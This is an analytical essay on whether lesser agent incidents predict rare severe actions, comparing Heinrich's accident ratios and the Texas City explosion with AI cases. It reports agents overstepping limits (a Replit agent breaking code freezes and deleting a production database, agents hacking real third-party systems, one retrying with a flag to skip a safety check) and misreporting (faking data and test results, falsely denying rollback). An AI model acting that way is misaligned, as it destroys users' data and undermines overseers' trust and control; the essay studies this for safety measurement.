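# Near-misses and precursor actions as predictors of rare severe actions by AI agents

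## Why severe agent actions are hard to count, and what might stand in for them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, change files, query a database or send a message. Nearly everything agents do is harmless, but on rare occasions one takes a severe action, meaning one that causes large or irreversible harm, such as deleting production data (the live data a business runs on) or breaking into a third party's systems. Far more often, agents attempt commands that a permission blocks, run risky commands that happen to break nothing, or begin destructive steps and then abandon them. Safety researchers have argued about whether such lesser events predict severe ones since Herbert Heinrich claimed in 1931 that minor and serious accidents occur in a fixed proportion. The question is new for AI agents, and there is little data to answer it.

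One severe action has an unusually full public record. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, whose company SaaStr runs a community for software founders, spent about nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On 17 July the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, admitted to running unauthorised commands and "panicking in response to empty queries". That explanation deserves little weight, since the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. The app was a demo, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and the only permanent loss was about 100 hours of work. A strict classifier might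 therefore label the incident a near-miss, an event that could have caused severe harm but did not.

Smaller incidents came before and after the deletion. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the start of the trouble to earlier on 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports and misreporting a software test. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post from the next day, which says the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before it deleted anything. On 20 July it broke another freeze, seconds after Lemkin had written that nobody could enforce one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) adds that he then found Replit could not guarantee to run a test without deleting a database.

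The broken freezes before the deletion may have been warnings, as they seem in hindsight, but the case is public because it ended badly. The reports on it don't include how often the agent broke freezes for other users who kept their databases. Without that count, nobody can tell whether a broken freeze is alarming or routine.

### How an agent comes to act

The model inside an agent only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format that specifies a tool and its input, such as a shell command to run. Software around the model, called scaffolding, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. A long task can involve hundreds of these calls.

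A permission is a rule that the software applies before it runs a call. The software may then allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the requests, many of them presumably without much thought. In auto mode, a second model judges each risky call before it runs. Replit's agent had no such check. A single database served both development and production, so a command meant for development ran on the live data.

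How often an agent makes a dangerous call depends partly on post-training, which follows a model's initial training and shapes how it behaves, including how it uses tools. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to ask when a task is ambiguous. But Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safety tuning can suppress unsafe behaviour and still leave rare failures.

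### Why counting severe actions fails

The obvious way to estimate the rate of severe actions is to run the agent many times and count them. Suppose each run has the same small probability p of a severe action and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in n runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If none occur, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations.

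By the rule of three, after 3,000 agent runs without a severe action, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean about 10,000 severe actions in 10 million runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 runs are too few to show that. Lowering the upper bound to one in 10 million runs takes 30 million runs without a severe action, and strictly speaking the count restarts with each new model or round of post-training. Yang and colleagues point out that with a billion people running agents, even a failure probability of one in a billion per run yields many failures.

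A clean record also does little to show which of two models is safer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a clean result on a 520-prompt test separates a model that does harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that does it once in 2,000. The clean result is 0.77 times as likely from the riskier model as from the safer one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would end up about 56% confident that the tested model was the safer one. At a harm rate of one in 100,000, the same clean result carries practically no information, but a single failure would be informative.

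This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent and that test conditions resemble deployment. Published test results often don't meet these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited such results and found an OpenAI result that came from repeated runs of a single task, an Anthropic result that counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and a Gemini report in which the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A reported "0%" with no denominator is worse, because rounding may hide failures.

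The steps of a long harmful task are easier to test one at a time than the whole task is, but how much such tests show depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated the difference in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent failed all ten test attempts at each. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support 97.5% confidence that the probability of completing the task stays under 1% for up to 169 attempts. That limit falls to 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

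Severe actions can sometimes be counted, but the counts are a poor basis for estimating rates. In 2026 Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real third-party systems. That is about one in 47,000, but with so few events the 95% range runs from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. In August the company found a fourth incident among transcripts the scan had missed, so both the numerator and the denominator had been wrong. The tests were also hacking exercises, which don't represent ordinary office work well. Public incident databases are no better for estimating rates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that they rely on voluntary reports and mostly public information. Such reports do not include the runs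 in which nothing happened.

### What kept the harm from happening

Less severe events could stand in for severe ones because they are common. They also vary in kind, and the most useful way to sort them is by what prevented the harm.

In a blocked attempt, an agent tries to take an action and a permission, filter or other barrier stops it. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check and which then retried with an option that skips the check. The new mode is meant to block calls like this. Replit's documentation now states that its agent cannot modify the production database, so the command that deleted Lemkin's data would today result only in a blocked attempt. A blocked attempt is evidence that the agent will try an action, but it doesn't show how much damage would have followed, and some blocked calls were never dangerous. In Anthropic's trials,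 the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager ones. At those rates, if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000 calls would produce about eight justified blocks and forty false alarms, so a raw count of blocks would consist mostly of false alarms.

In other cases, no barrier stops the action and only luck prevents harm. These harmless risky actions include most of the freeze violations in Lemkin's project. They may also include a case in Anthropic's log in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, where the harm depended on who else could read it. Such actions are in one respect more worrying than blocked attempts, because no barrier would have prevented the harm. But the category also includes very minor actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and classified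 0.8% of them, around 8,000, as irreversible, and its example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

In an aborted step, the agent plans or begins a harmful action, then gives it up unprompted. This may be reassuring because the agent's own restraint worked, or worrying because the agent got that far and may not stop next time. It is also easy to inflate the count by including ordinary caution. When Claude Code pauses on its own, the most common reason is to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of pauses). Another 11% of pauses are to get approval before acting, and even those need not involve anything harmful.

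Blocked attempts, lucky escapes and aborted steps could each rise for a different reason, so adding them into one total loses the information needed to tell those reasons apart.

### From lesser events to a severe rate

A simple identity connects the frequent events to the rare ones. Sort the lesser events into types that do not overlap, and count every occurrence of a type, including the few that end in severe harm. Write r for the rate of a type and s for its conditional severity, the probability that an event of that type becomes a severe one. Write u for the rate of severe events that had no lesser form, those that arrive without belonging to any type on the list. Then

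severe rate = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + … + rₖsₖ + u

The identity is true by definition, so any disagreement is about its terms. Invented figures show why the terms matter. Suppose that a million runs contain 2,000 broken freezes, of which one in 10,000 ends in severe harm, and 50 destructive commands aimed at production data, of which one in 20 does. Suppose also that one severe event occurs without any precursor. The severe rate is then 0.2 + 2.5 + 1, or 3.7 per million runs. If new post-training halves the broken freezes and changes nothing else, lesser events fall by 49%, but the severe rate falls only to 3.6 per million.

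The identity saves effort only when its parts are easier to measure than the whole. In the example, ordinary logs would supply the count of 50 destructive commands, and a few hundred replays in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the system) would give a usable estimate of the one-in-20 figure. Conditional severity is harder to measure in finer detail. Yang and colleagues consider its most detailed form, the exact probability that a half-finished run will end in the rare event. Computing it requires summing over every way the run might continue. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, has about 10⁴⁷ possible continuations of just ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write). At the start of a run, before the agent has done anything, this probability is the rate of the rare event itself, which is what the identity was supposed to help estimate.

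Severities measured in a sandbox may also not carry over outside it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of two steps that both succeed if a hidden condition holds and both fail otherwise. If the condition holds in one of every 1,000 campaigns, testing each step separately in fresh campaigns gives a success rate of one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both steps succeed once in a million campaigns, but the true rate is one in 1,000 because the steps succeed together. An agent that has reasoned its way into ignoring one instruction may be in such a condition when it reaches the next.

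These difficulties affect estimates of a rate much more than rankings of two systems. If one agent has a lower rate of every type of lesser event, and the severities and u are the same for both agents, it has the lower severe rate whatever the severities are. Developers mostly publish comparative figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which the new model drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in production: 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. The ranking of the three models is more informative than the percentages, which don't measure how often each model damages real production systems.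 Even the ranking depends on the severities being the same across models, since a more capable model might make fewer destructive attempts but complete more of them.

Broken freezes could also predict deletions without causing them, if both happen because an agent follows instructions unreliably. Making the code read-only would then eliminate broken freezes without making deletions any less likely. Replit's main repair had the opposite effect. Separating the databases did not stop the agent from breaking freezes, and SaaStr doubted that the company's other changes would enforce one, but a broken freeze could no longer destroy a customer's live data. In the identity, s fell and r did not change. Any ratio of broken freezes to lost databases calculated before the repair would therefore not have applied afterwards.

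There are three views in industrial safety on whether lesser events can be used to estimate the risk of severe ones. Heinrich's followers hold that the ratio between the two is stable enough for a count of lesser events to substitute for a count of severe ones. Their critics hold that severe events have their own causes, so the number of lesser events can fall for years while the danger stays the same. Others hold that lesser events do predict severe ones if each is weighted by how close it came to disaster.

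## The view that minor and serious events occur in a stable proportion

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. The 300:29:1 ratio, usually drawn as a triangle or pyramid, probably became the most familiar picture in workplace safety. Part of its appeal was the hope that managers could prevent serious accidents by preventing trivial ones.

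In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, a paper for actuaries, Heinrich said he thought insurers kept the wrong records for preventing accidents. He described a worker who removes the guard from a lathe's gears against instructions and gets hurt. Insurers filed such a case under lathes and gears, which helped them set premiums. Heinrich argued that to prevent the next one, they needed to record the cause as disregard of instruction. He also distinguished between the cause (a worker's unsafe practice), the accident (his collision with a fixed object) and the injury (his broken arm). Separating accidents from injuries makes it meaningful to ask how often one leads to the other.

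### What 300:29:1 counts

Heinrich's term "major injury" included much milder injuries than it suggests. Manuele, a safety consultant and critic of Heinrich, compared all four editions of the book in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) and found nearly identical definitions in each. A major injury was any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. A minor injury was a scratch, bruise or cut that needed only first aid. A no-injury accident was an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have caused injury or damage. Heinrich noted that the great majority of major injuries were not deaths, fractures or dismemberments, but many people who cite the ratio miss this. Manuele describes a safety director who believed that one death and 30 lost-time injuries in a year confirmed the ratio, although all 31 cases were major injuries by Heinrich's definitions.

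Later writers disagree about how many cases Heinrich used for his ratio. The figure of 75,000 comes from a different calculation in the same book, in which he used 12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners to conclude that unsafe acts caused 88% of accidents, unsafe conditions caused 10%, and the other 2% were unpreventable. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) refers to an analysis of about 50,000 incidents, but that number does not appear in any of the passages on the ratio that Manuele quotes. Heinrich mentioned only "a most interesting and absorbing study" in the first three editions, then wrote of "over 5,000 cases" in the fourth, published in 1959. The 50,000 could be the 5,000 figure with an extra zero, but that is a guess.

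Heinrich's records seem to be lost. Manuele could not find them, and Dan Petersen, who co-wrote a fifth edition, said he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. So nobody can check how Heinrich counted the no-injury accidents. Those counts almost certainly didn't come from insurance claims, since people don't claim for accidents that hurt nobody, and Heinrich wrote that few data on such accidents existed. The ratio would be imprecise even with good records. If the 5,000 cases were accidents that divided as he reported, about 15 were major injuries, and with a count that small, chance variation means the true figure could be anywhere from about 180 to 540 no-injury accidents per major injury.

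Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents. In his 1931 chart, they "all have the same cause". In the second edition, in 1941, they became accidents "of the same kind", and in the third, in 1950, they also involved the same person. He did not explain the changes. They matter to the dispute because some critics attack a cruder claim, that any minor injury foreshadows any serious one. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, complains that several recent critics attribute claims to Heinrich that a proper reading of his work does not support. Under the 1941 wording, a slip on an oily floor that ends in a bruise is compared with a similar slip that ends in a fractured skull. This makes a shared cause more plausible but a single ratio less so, because slips on a level floor and slips at the edge of a roof are different kinds of accident and ought to have different ratios.

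### Later ratios

Frank Bird, who worked for the Insurance Company of North America, published a much larger study in 1969. He analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and arrived at a ratio of 1:10:30:600. For each major injury there were ten minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents that caused no injury or damage. The figure of 600 came from interviews, since companies seldom kept records of such incidents.

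*Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) collects this and other ratios, including one from Fletcher's 1972 study of 50 plants in 12 countries, all owned by one multinational. It also reproduces figures for separate British industries, which Britain's safety regulator published in 1994.

| Count | Most severe tier | Lesser injuries | Events without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 | 300 |
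| Bird, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 | 630, of which 30 damaged property |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 | 175 |
| British food manufacture | 1 reportable injury | 5 | 48 |
| British oil production | 1 reportable injury | 4 | 126 |
| British hospital | 1 reportable injury | 10 | 195 |
| British construction | 1 reportable injury | 56 | 3,569 |

Definitions account for some of the spread. Heinrich's no-injury accidents could include damage to property, so his 300 is best compared with Bird's 630, which also includes it, rather than with Bird's 600. The injuries that British employers had to report in the 1990s also differed from those that American employers reported to insurers in the 1920s. But the four British rows use the same headings, and construction still has 74 times as many no-injury events per reportable injury as food manufacture. That gap may partly reflect how diligently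 people recorded trivial events and partly the work itself.

The proportion also changes over time. In British labour force surveys, the number of minor injuries for each major one rose from about 7 in 1990 to about 13 in 1995–96. All of these studies found more minor events than serious ones, but in different proportions.

### Three claims that people run together

People who cite the triangle often make three claims at once. The first is that the ratio of minor to serious events is constant. The second, the common-cause hypothesis, is that minor and serious events have the same causes. Heinrich held that the main causes of no-injury accidents are, on average, "identical with the predominant causes of major injuries". The third is that reducing minor events will reduce serious ones in proportion. Rebbitt finds this claim in a later book by Bird and George Germain, who wrote that a company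 can shrink the whole pyramid by reporting, investigating and preventing its minor incidents.

A constant ratio doesn't require a common cause. In a warehouse, cuts from box-cutters and collisions between forklifts might both become more frequent as people work longer hours. The ratio of cuts to collisions could then hold steady for years, and a manager could use the cuts to forecast the collisions, but handing out gloves would reduce only the cuts.

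Even when minor and serious accidents share the same causes, reducing minor accidents doesn't necessarily reduce serious ones by the same proportion. Suppose a factory has 100 minor accidents and ten serious ones a year. Haste causes 90 of the minor accidents and one of the serious ones, and poor maintenance causes the rest. Eliminating haste would cut minor accidents by 90% but serious ones by only 10%.

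Minor and serious accidents can fall by the same proportion even if the ratio between them isn't constant across factories. One factory might have 50 minor accidents for each serious one, and another might have 1,000. If a single cause is behind all the accidents in each factory, halving that cause halves both kinds of accident in both factories. The two kinds can also fall together without sharing a cause. For example, an inspector who comes to investigate minor cuts might also order repairs to forklift brakes, which prevents serious accidents.

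Under the identity for the severe rate, severe events fall roughly in proportion to lesser ones if every type of lesser event falls by the same percentage, conditional severity (s) stays the same, and few severe events have no lesser form (u is small). Even a stable historical ratio does not establish any of these conditions.

### Why the view is attractive

The best argument for the view is that luck can decide whether a dangerous act hurts anyone. A worker may clear a jammed machine without switching it off hundreds of times, and then lose a finger doing it the same way. Yorio and Moore, who studied US mines, make a similar point about unplanned roof falls, many of which hurt nobody but could easily have killed someone. If luck decides the outcome, the harmless occasions are as much evidence of the danger as the harmful one.

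If this argument's premise is true and, using Heinrich's numbers, every accident has the same one-in-330 chance of causing a major injury, then a plant that has 330 accidents will escape without a major injury about 37% of the time and have two or more about 26% of the time. Two equally dangerous plants could easily end the year with zero and two major injuries, so the number of accidents would be a better guide to the risk in each than the number of major injuries. On the same premise, a major injury is as likely to come first as last in a series of accidents, although Heinrich suggested a fixed order when he wrote that a careless act occurs about 300 times before a serious injury.

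Frequent events also give data sooner. If a plant averages 300 no-injury accidents and one major injury a year, and both rates double, the no-injury accidents go from about 25 a month to about 50. A manager who keeps good records would notice within a month or two. Major injuries go from an average of one a year to two, but about a quarter of years would have had two or more even at the old rate, so the manager might need several years of injury data to be confident that anything had changed. This advantage depends on the two rates rising together.

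Near-misses also let people learn without anyone getting hurt, whatever the ratio of minor to serious events. One report of a missing guard is enough reason to replace it. Yorio and Moore add that minor incidents let workers practise analysing risks, help managers monitor how well a site is running, and help regulators judge its management. These are good reasons to collect reports of lesser events, but weaker reasons to trust the total as a measure of danger.

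### What careful defenders claim now

Careful defenders no longer claim a universal number. Rebbitt argues that each organisation has its own pyramid, which it can calculate from its own records and update over a rolling 12 months. A departure from the usual ratio would be an early warning that something had changed, though the change might only be in how people report incidents. Yorio and Moore found no evidence in the mining data for a "hard and fast ratio", but they still expect that reducing lesser events will reduce deaths, by "an unknown proportion". NIOSH, the US workplace-safety institute, explains their study in *The "safety triangle"* (2018). It describes the association as one within individual mines, and says its strength depends on how researchers define severity. *Heinrich Revisited*, another paper on US mines, also defends the triangle for individual mines.

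This claim is much weaker than Heinrich's. A manager could use it to judge that a site is probably more dangerous this year than last, but not to predict the number of deaths. To estimate the rate of serious events, the site would need its own ratio, which it could calculate only after a fair number of serious events. By then, it could estimate the rate directly from those events. The ratio might still help it detect later changes sooner, but only while the ratio stayed stable.

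### The same view applied to agents

Applied to agents, the view would be that most severe actions are ordinary overreach that turned out badly. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what its instructions or permissions allow, for instance by breaking a code freeze or using credentials nobody offered it. Usually access controls block the overreach or it does no damage, but occasionally the same habit causes severe damage because the agent is working on live data. On this view, the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database through the same habit that had led it to break earlier freezes.

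Heinrich's claim is in one respect easier to test on AI agents than on factory workers. Manuele thinks it implausible that Heinrich could have found enough accidents of the same kind involving the same person, but a developer can give one model the same task 330 times in an afternoon. They can also keep the model fixed and change its permissions or the data it can access, which would show how much the outcome depends on the model's surroundings.

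Blocked attempts have no exact counterpart in the triangle, though. Heinrich's no-injury accidents were events that happened, such as a fall, whereas a working barrier prevents the event. The closest equivalent to a blocked attempt is an unsafe act that leads to no accident. Heinrich guessed in 1959 that 500 to 1,000 or more unsafe acts or exposures to hazards precede each narrow escape. At 300 narrow escapes per major injury, that is at least 150,000 unsafe acts or exposures for each major injury, far more than the 300 careless acts in his earlier warning. A ratio for agents could differ as widely depending on whether it counted blocked attempts or risky actions that went through and did no harm.

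A universal ratio for agents is not credible, since a repair like Replit's separation of its databases changes the ratio. The modern, site-specific version of the view would apply to one model with a fixed set of tools and permissions, doing similar work. If this version is right, the risk of a severe action is higher in months when the agent makes more attempts to get around its restrictions. Investigators should find that the blocked attempts come from the same failings that lead to severe actions. Post-training that makes the agent less inclined to overreach should reduce both the attempts and the severe actions, though not necessarily by the same percentage.

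## The view that severe events have causes of their own

By the mid-2000s many American companies had lowered their injury rates, but their workers were dying about as often as before. *Preventing death on the job* (Nash, 2008) reported that this was leading more and more safety professionals to doubt Heinrich's triangle. Fred Manuele, who compared the four editions of Heinrich's book, had been attacking the triangle since at least 2002.

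In a 2011 article, Manuele urged the profession to abandon two "myths": that workers' unsafe acts are the main cause of accidents, and that reducing the number of accidents reduces severe injuries to the same degree. The first myth supports the second, because if careless acts cause both minor and fatal injuries, training people to avoid those acts should prevent both. Manuele thinks the most important causes are usually decisions about design, maintenance and staffing, which a campaign against carelessness does not change.

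He gives the example of a plant that produces a colourless, odourless toxic gas. The gas detectors are wearing out, but managers decline to replace them and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let employees enter the area without testing for gas. Eventually the detector and the alarm both fail, and an employee walks in and dies. Counting cuts and sprains at this plant would not have hinted at the danger, but counting untested entries or detector breakdowns would have. The example therefore supports tracking some kinds of lesser events but not others.

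Manuele also makes a stronger claim, that many serious accidents are "singular and unique events" with few precedents on record. He draws on long experience, including his reading of more than 1,700 investigation reports. But he estimates that about 80% of those reports had inadequate information on causes, so precedents may seem rare only because nobody wrote them down.

### Fewer injuries, about as many deaths

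Manuele's main figures come from the National Council on Compensation Insurance, which collects data on American workers' compensation claims. Between 1999 and 2003, the frequency of claims below $2,000 fell sharply. In percentage terms, the frequency of claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much, and that of claims above $50,000 about a fifth as much. EHS Today's *ASSE* (2005) describes a talk in which he showed a similar pattern in time off work. Among injuries that led to absences, the share that kept people away for more than 20 days rose from 1995 to 2001.

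Nash compared injuries with deaths. Every major national measure of recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, fell from 2003 onward. The number of deaths rose between 2003 and 2006, but the death rate did not change, so the rise probably reflects a larger workforce. Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities*, described the same divergence nationally and at individual sites and companies. Krause's consultancy worked for clients who were worried about this divergence, so the companies may not be typical.

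These figures are good evidence against the claim that minor and serious injuries fall in proportion, but weaker evidence that the two have separate causes. Expensive claims also fell, though by less, as would happen if one shared cause accounted for most minor injuries and a few serious ones. *Getting Off the Plateau* (2018) notes that the number of serious injuries had fallen even as their share of claims grew, and Manuele (2008), in *Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, grants that both serious injuries and deaths had fallen significantly over the previous few decades.

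Changes in reporting could also produce the divergence. A minor injury such as a sprained wrist is easier to hide than a death, and employees have more reason to hide it if a report would cost the whole team a bonus. If employees used to report 80% of minor injuries and now report 60%, the recorded rate falls by a quarter even if the actual rate stays the same. Rebbitt accepts that injury rates have fallen much faster than deaths since the 1990s, and cites work that gives poor reporting as the main reason.

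A changed mix of work could do the same. Suppose that factory work causes 6,000 minor injuries and two deaths a year per 100,000 workers, and that road haulage causes 3,000 minor injuries and 20 deaths. If haulage grows from 10% of the workforce to 20% and factory work shrinks from 90% to 80%, minor injuries fall by 5% and deaths rise by 47%, even though the risk in each job is unchanged. These figures are invented, but the kind of work does seem to matter. Nash describes a task force that collected 72 deaths and near-deaths from 17 companies. Contractors were involved in 33 of them, though they probably made up far less than half of the workforce, and their cases came disproportionately from construction, renovation and field service. A company that hands such work to contractors can lower its own employees' injury rate without making the work safer.

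The common-cause hypothesis could still be true under either explanation. But a manager who used the injury count to judge the risk of death would still be misled, because the count fell and the risk did not.

### Texas City

The case critics cite most is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the accident. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance, and for more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower while the outlet valve was shut. The level gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the relief valves. These discharged into a drum whose stack vented to the open air. A modern design would have sent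 the vapour to a flare to burn off safely. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around office trailers, some of which were as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured another 180 people.

The refinery had been doing well by the measure BP watched most closely, the recordable injury rate. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to a senior executive, and before the explosion the rate was a third of the industry average. Three people died at the site in 2004, but a death counts as at most one injury in such a rate, and the official version excludes deaths. The injury rate was the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003–04. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far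 "may be the best ever". According to one BP executive, the company's leaders had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because injury rates had improved.

Some of that improvement may not have been real. The site's own plan for 2005 warned that people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

Other counts were getting worse. Losses of containment at the refinery, meaning escapes of material from pipes and vessels, rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004, according to the Baker panel, an outside inquiry that BP commissioned (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that in the previous five years, liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half it had stayed there for over an hour. Flammable material had also escaped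 from the same stack in eight earlier incidents. Three of these never entered any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents.

The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials and energy contained. At Texas City, personal safety gave no information about process safety because the two depended on different things. The tower overflowed because of a gauge, an alarm and a valve, and the death toll depended on where BP had put the trailers. None of these affects whether a worker falls off a ladder, which depends on the ladder, the worker and perhaps a harness, so the refinery would have recorded the same number of falls whether or not the gauge worked. BP's programme to improve behaviour logged 48,000 observations of people at work at the site in 2004, but it did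 not usually look at process equipment either.

The panel believed that most accidents of either kind stem from weaknesses in how a company manages safety, so falls and leaks might well increase together at a badly run site. But a company can manage one hazard well and another badly, and the panel concluded that injury rates at BP's five US refineries were "not predictive" of process safety.

The sample is only five refineries, and Texas City is well known because of its explosion. The process measures are also imperfect predictors. BP's refinery at Toledo, Ohio, had 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as any of the other three refineries on the same chart, but no comparable disaster. BP's incomplete figures show that overdue inspections at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, which would have looked like progress.

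After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas in 1989, the US workplace safety regulator concluded that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures. EHS Today's *CSB* (2012) reports that investigators of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster found that oil companies, trade associations and regulators also relied on injury figures.

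The Texas City refinery accident supports Manuele's view that injury rates are a poor guide to severe events, but not his view that such events have unique causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that what went wrong in the fatal startup was "more serious in degree but similar in kind" to what had gone wrong in earlier ones. The refinery had plenty of precursors, but its managers were tracking injury rates instead.

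### A large source of harm and several failed barriers

The general argument is that a severe event needs two things that most minor accidents lack: a large source of harm, such as a tower full of fuel, and the failure of several barriers at once.

Suppose that operators overfill a tower ten times a year, and that a gauge, an alarm and a flare each have a one-in-ten chance of failing to prevent harm. If they fail independently, all three fail together in one overfill out of 1,000, which causes a disaster about once a century. If neglect raises each chance to three in ten, a disaster happens about once every four years. Disasters become 27 times as frequent without any change in the number of sprained ankles. In the identity for the severe rate, sprained ankles have a conditional severity of practically zero for explosions, so their number hardly affects the explosion rate.

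Real barriers often protect less well than this because they don't fail independently. A tight budget or a rushed schedule can weaken all of them at once. At Texas City, managers knew before the startup that the level gauge, a sight glass for checking the level by eye and a pressure valve were all faulty, and had repaired none of them.

But the calculation also shows the limits of the argument. Neglect that makes each of three barriers fail three times as often makes all three fail together 27 times as often, and anyone who tested the gauges regularly would soon notice the individual failures. So the argument rules out as predictors only the lesser events that involve neither the source of harm nor its barriers. Manuele himself allows that frequent accidents may predict severe ones if they involve a source of high energy, such as powered vehicles or live electrical equipment.

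### The same argument applied to agents

For AI agents, the argument is an inference from industry, because the record of severe actions is too short to test it. An agent with a delete command can delete an unneeded temporary file just by misunderstanding an instruction. An agent that spends hours breaking into another company's network must be able to find and exploit weaknesses, have some route into the network, and persist through many failures. It probably also has some goal that the break-in serves.

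Careless damage and break-ins could even move in opposite directions as models improve. A better model probably misreads fewer instructions, so it deletes fewer files by mistake, but it is also better at each step of a break-in. If a break-in takes four steps and the model's chance of success at each rises from 10% to 30%, its chance of completing all four rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 120. On this view, the steep drop in newer Claude models' failures on Anthropic's test of destructive actions suggests less careless damage but is little evidence about break-ins.

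The comparison with industry is imperfect because a ladder and a distillation tower have no parts in common, whereas the same model might produce both a careless deletion and a break-in. A general readiness to disregard limits could contribute to both, but only experiments on the models can show whether it does.

Defenders of the triangle can also reply that a small slip becomes severe when it happens on a production system. A command that clears a scratch folder may differ only in its path from one that destroys a customer's records. Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database without unusual skill or a stolen password. A refinery worker who trips on the stairs can't overfill a tower, but an agent with broad permissions may be able to reach live data even during a trivial task.

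I think this reply succeeds for accidental destruction, as long as the agent's access stays the same.

If an agent deletes the wrong thing 100 times a month, and one in 100 of those mistakes hits live data, it does severe damage about once a month, and halving the mistakes halves the damage. Critics answer that a count of mistakes leaves out the agent's access. Giving the agent a production password can multiply the rate of severe damage overnight without changing the number of mistakes. The argument for halving mistakes also doesn't extend to break-ins, which seldom happen through one wrong path.

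Some severe actions combine the two. In the incidents that Anthropic found among its cybersecurity tests, the exercise called for hacking, which takes skill and persistence, but the models caused harm because the systems they hacked belonged to real third parties. A count of careless deletions probably would not have predicted that harm, and neither would a count of break-ins that agents attempted without being asked.

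## The view that lesser events predict only when weighted by how close they came

A plain count of denied commands gives an agent's attempt to write to a scratch folder the same weight as its attempt to delete a production database. Supporters of the third view think this is why plain counts mislead. They agree with Manuele that most minor events have little to do with disasters, but they think disasters usually have precursors that people can find in ordinary records. So they apply the identity for the severe rate, multiplying the number of lesser events of each kind by that kind's conditional severity (the chance that one turns severe) and adding up the results.

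The invented figures below are for an agent whose permissions deny 905 actions in a million sessions.

| Denied action | Number | Conditional severity | Expected severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a scratch folder | 900 | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| Deletion of production data | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The total is about 0.25 severe events per million sessions, or one in every four million. The five deletions make up less than 1% of the denials but 99.6% of the expected harm. If deletions rose from five to ten, the number of denials would barely change but the expected harm would double.

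Weighting can also reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent with 200 denied writes and ten denied deletions would have less than a quarter as many denials as the first, but twice the expected harm.

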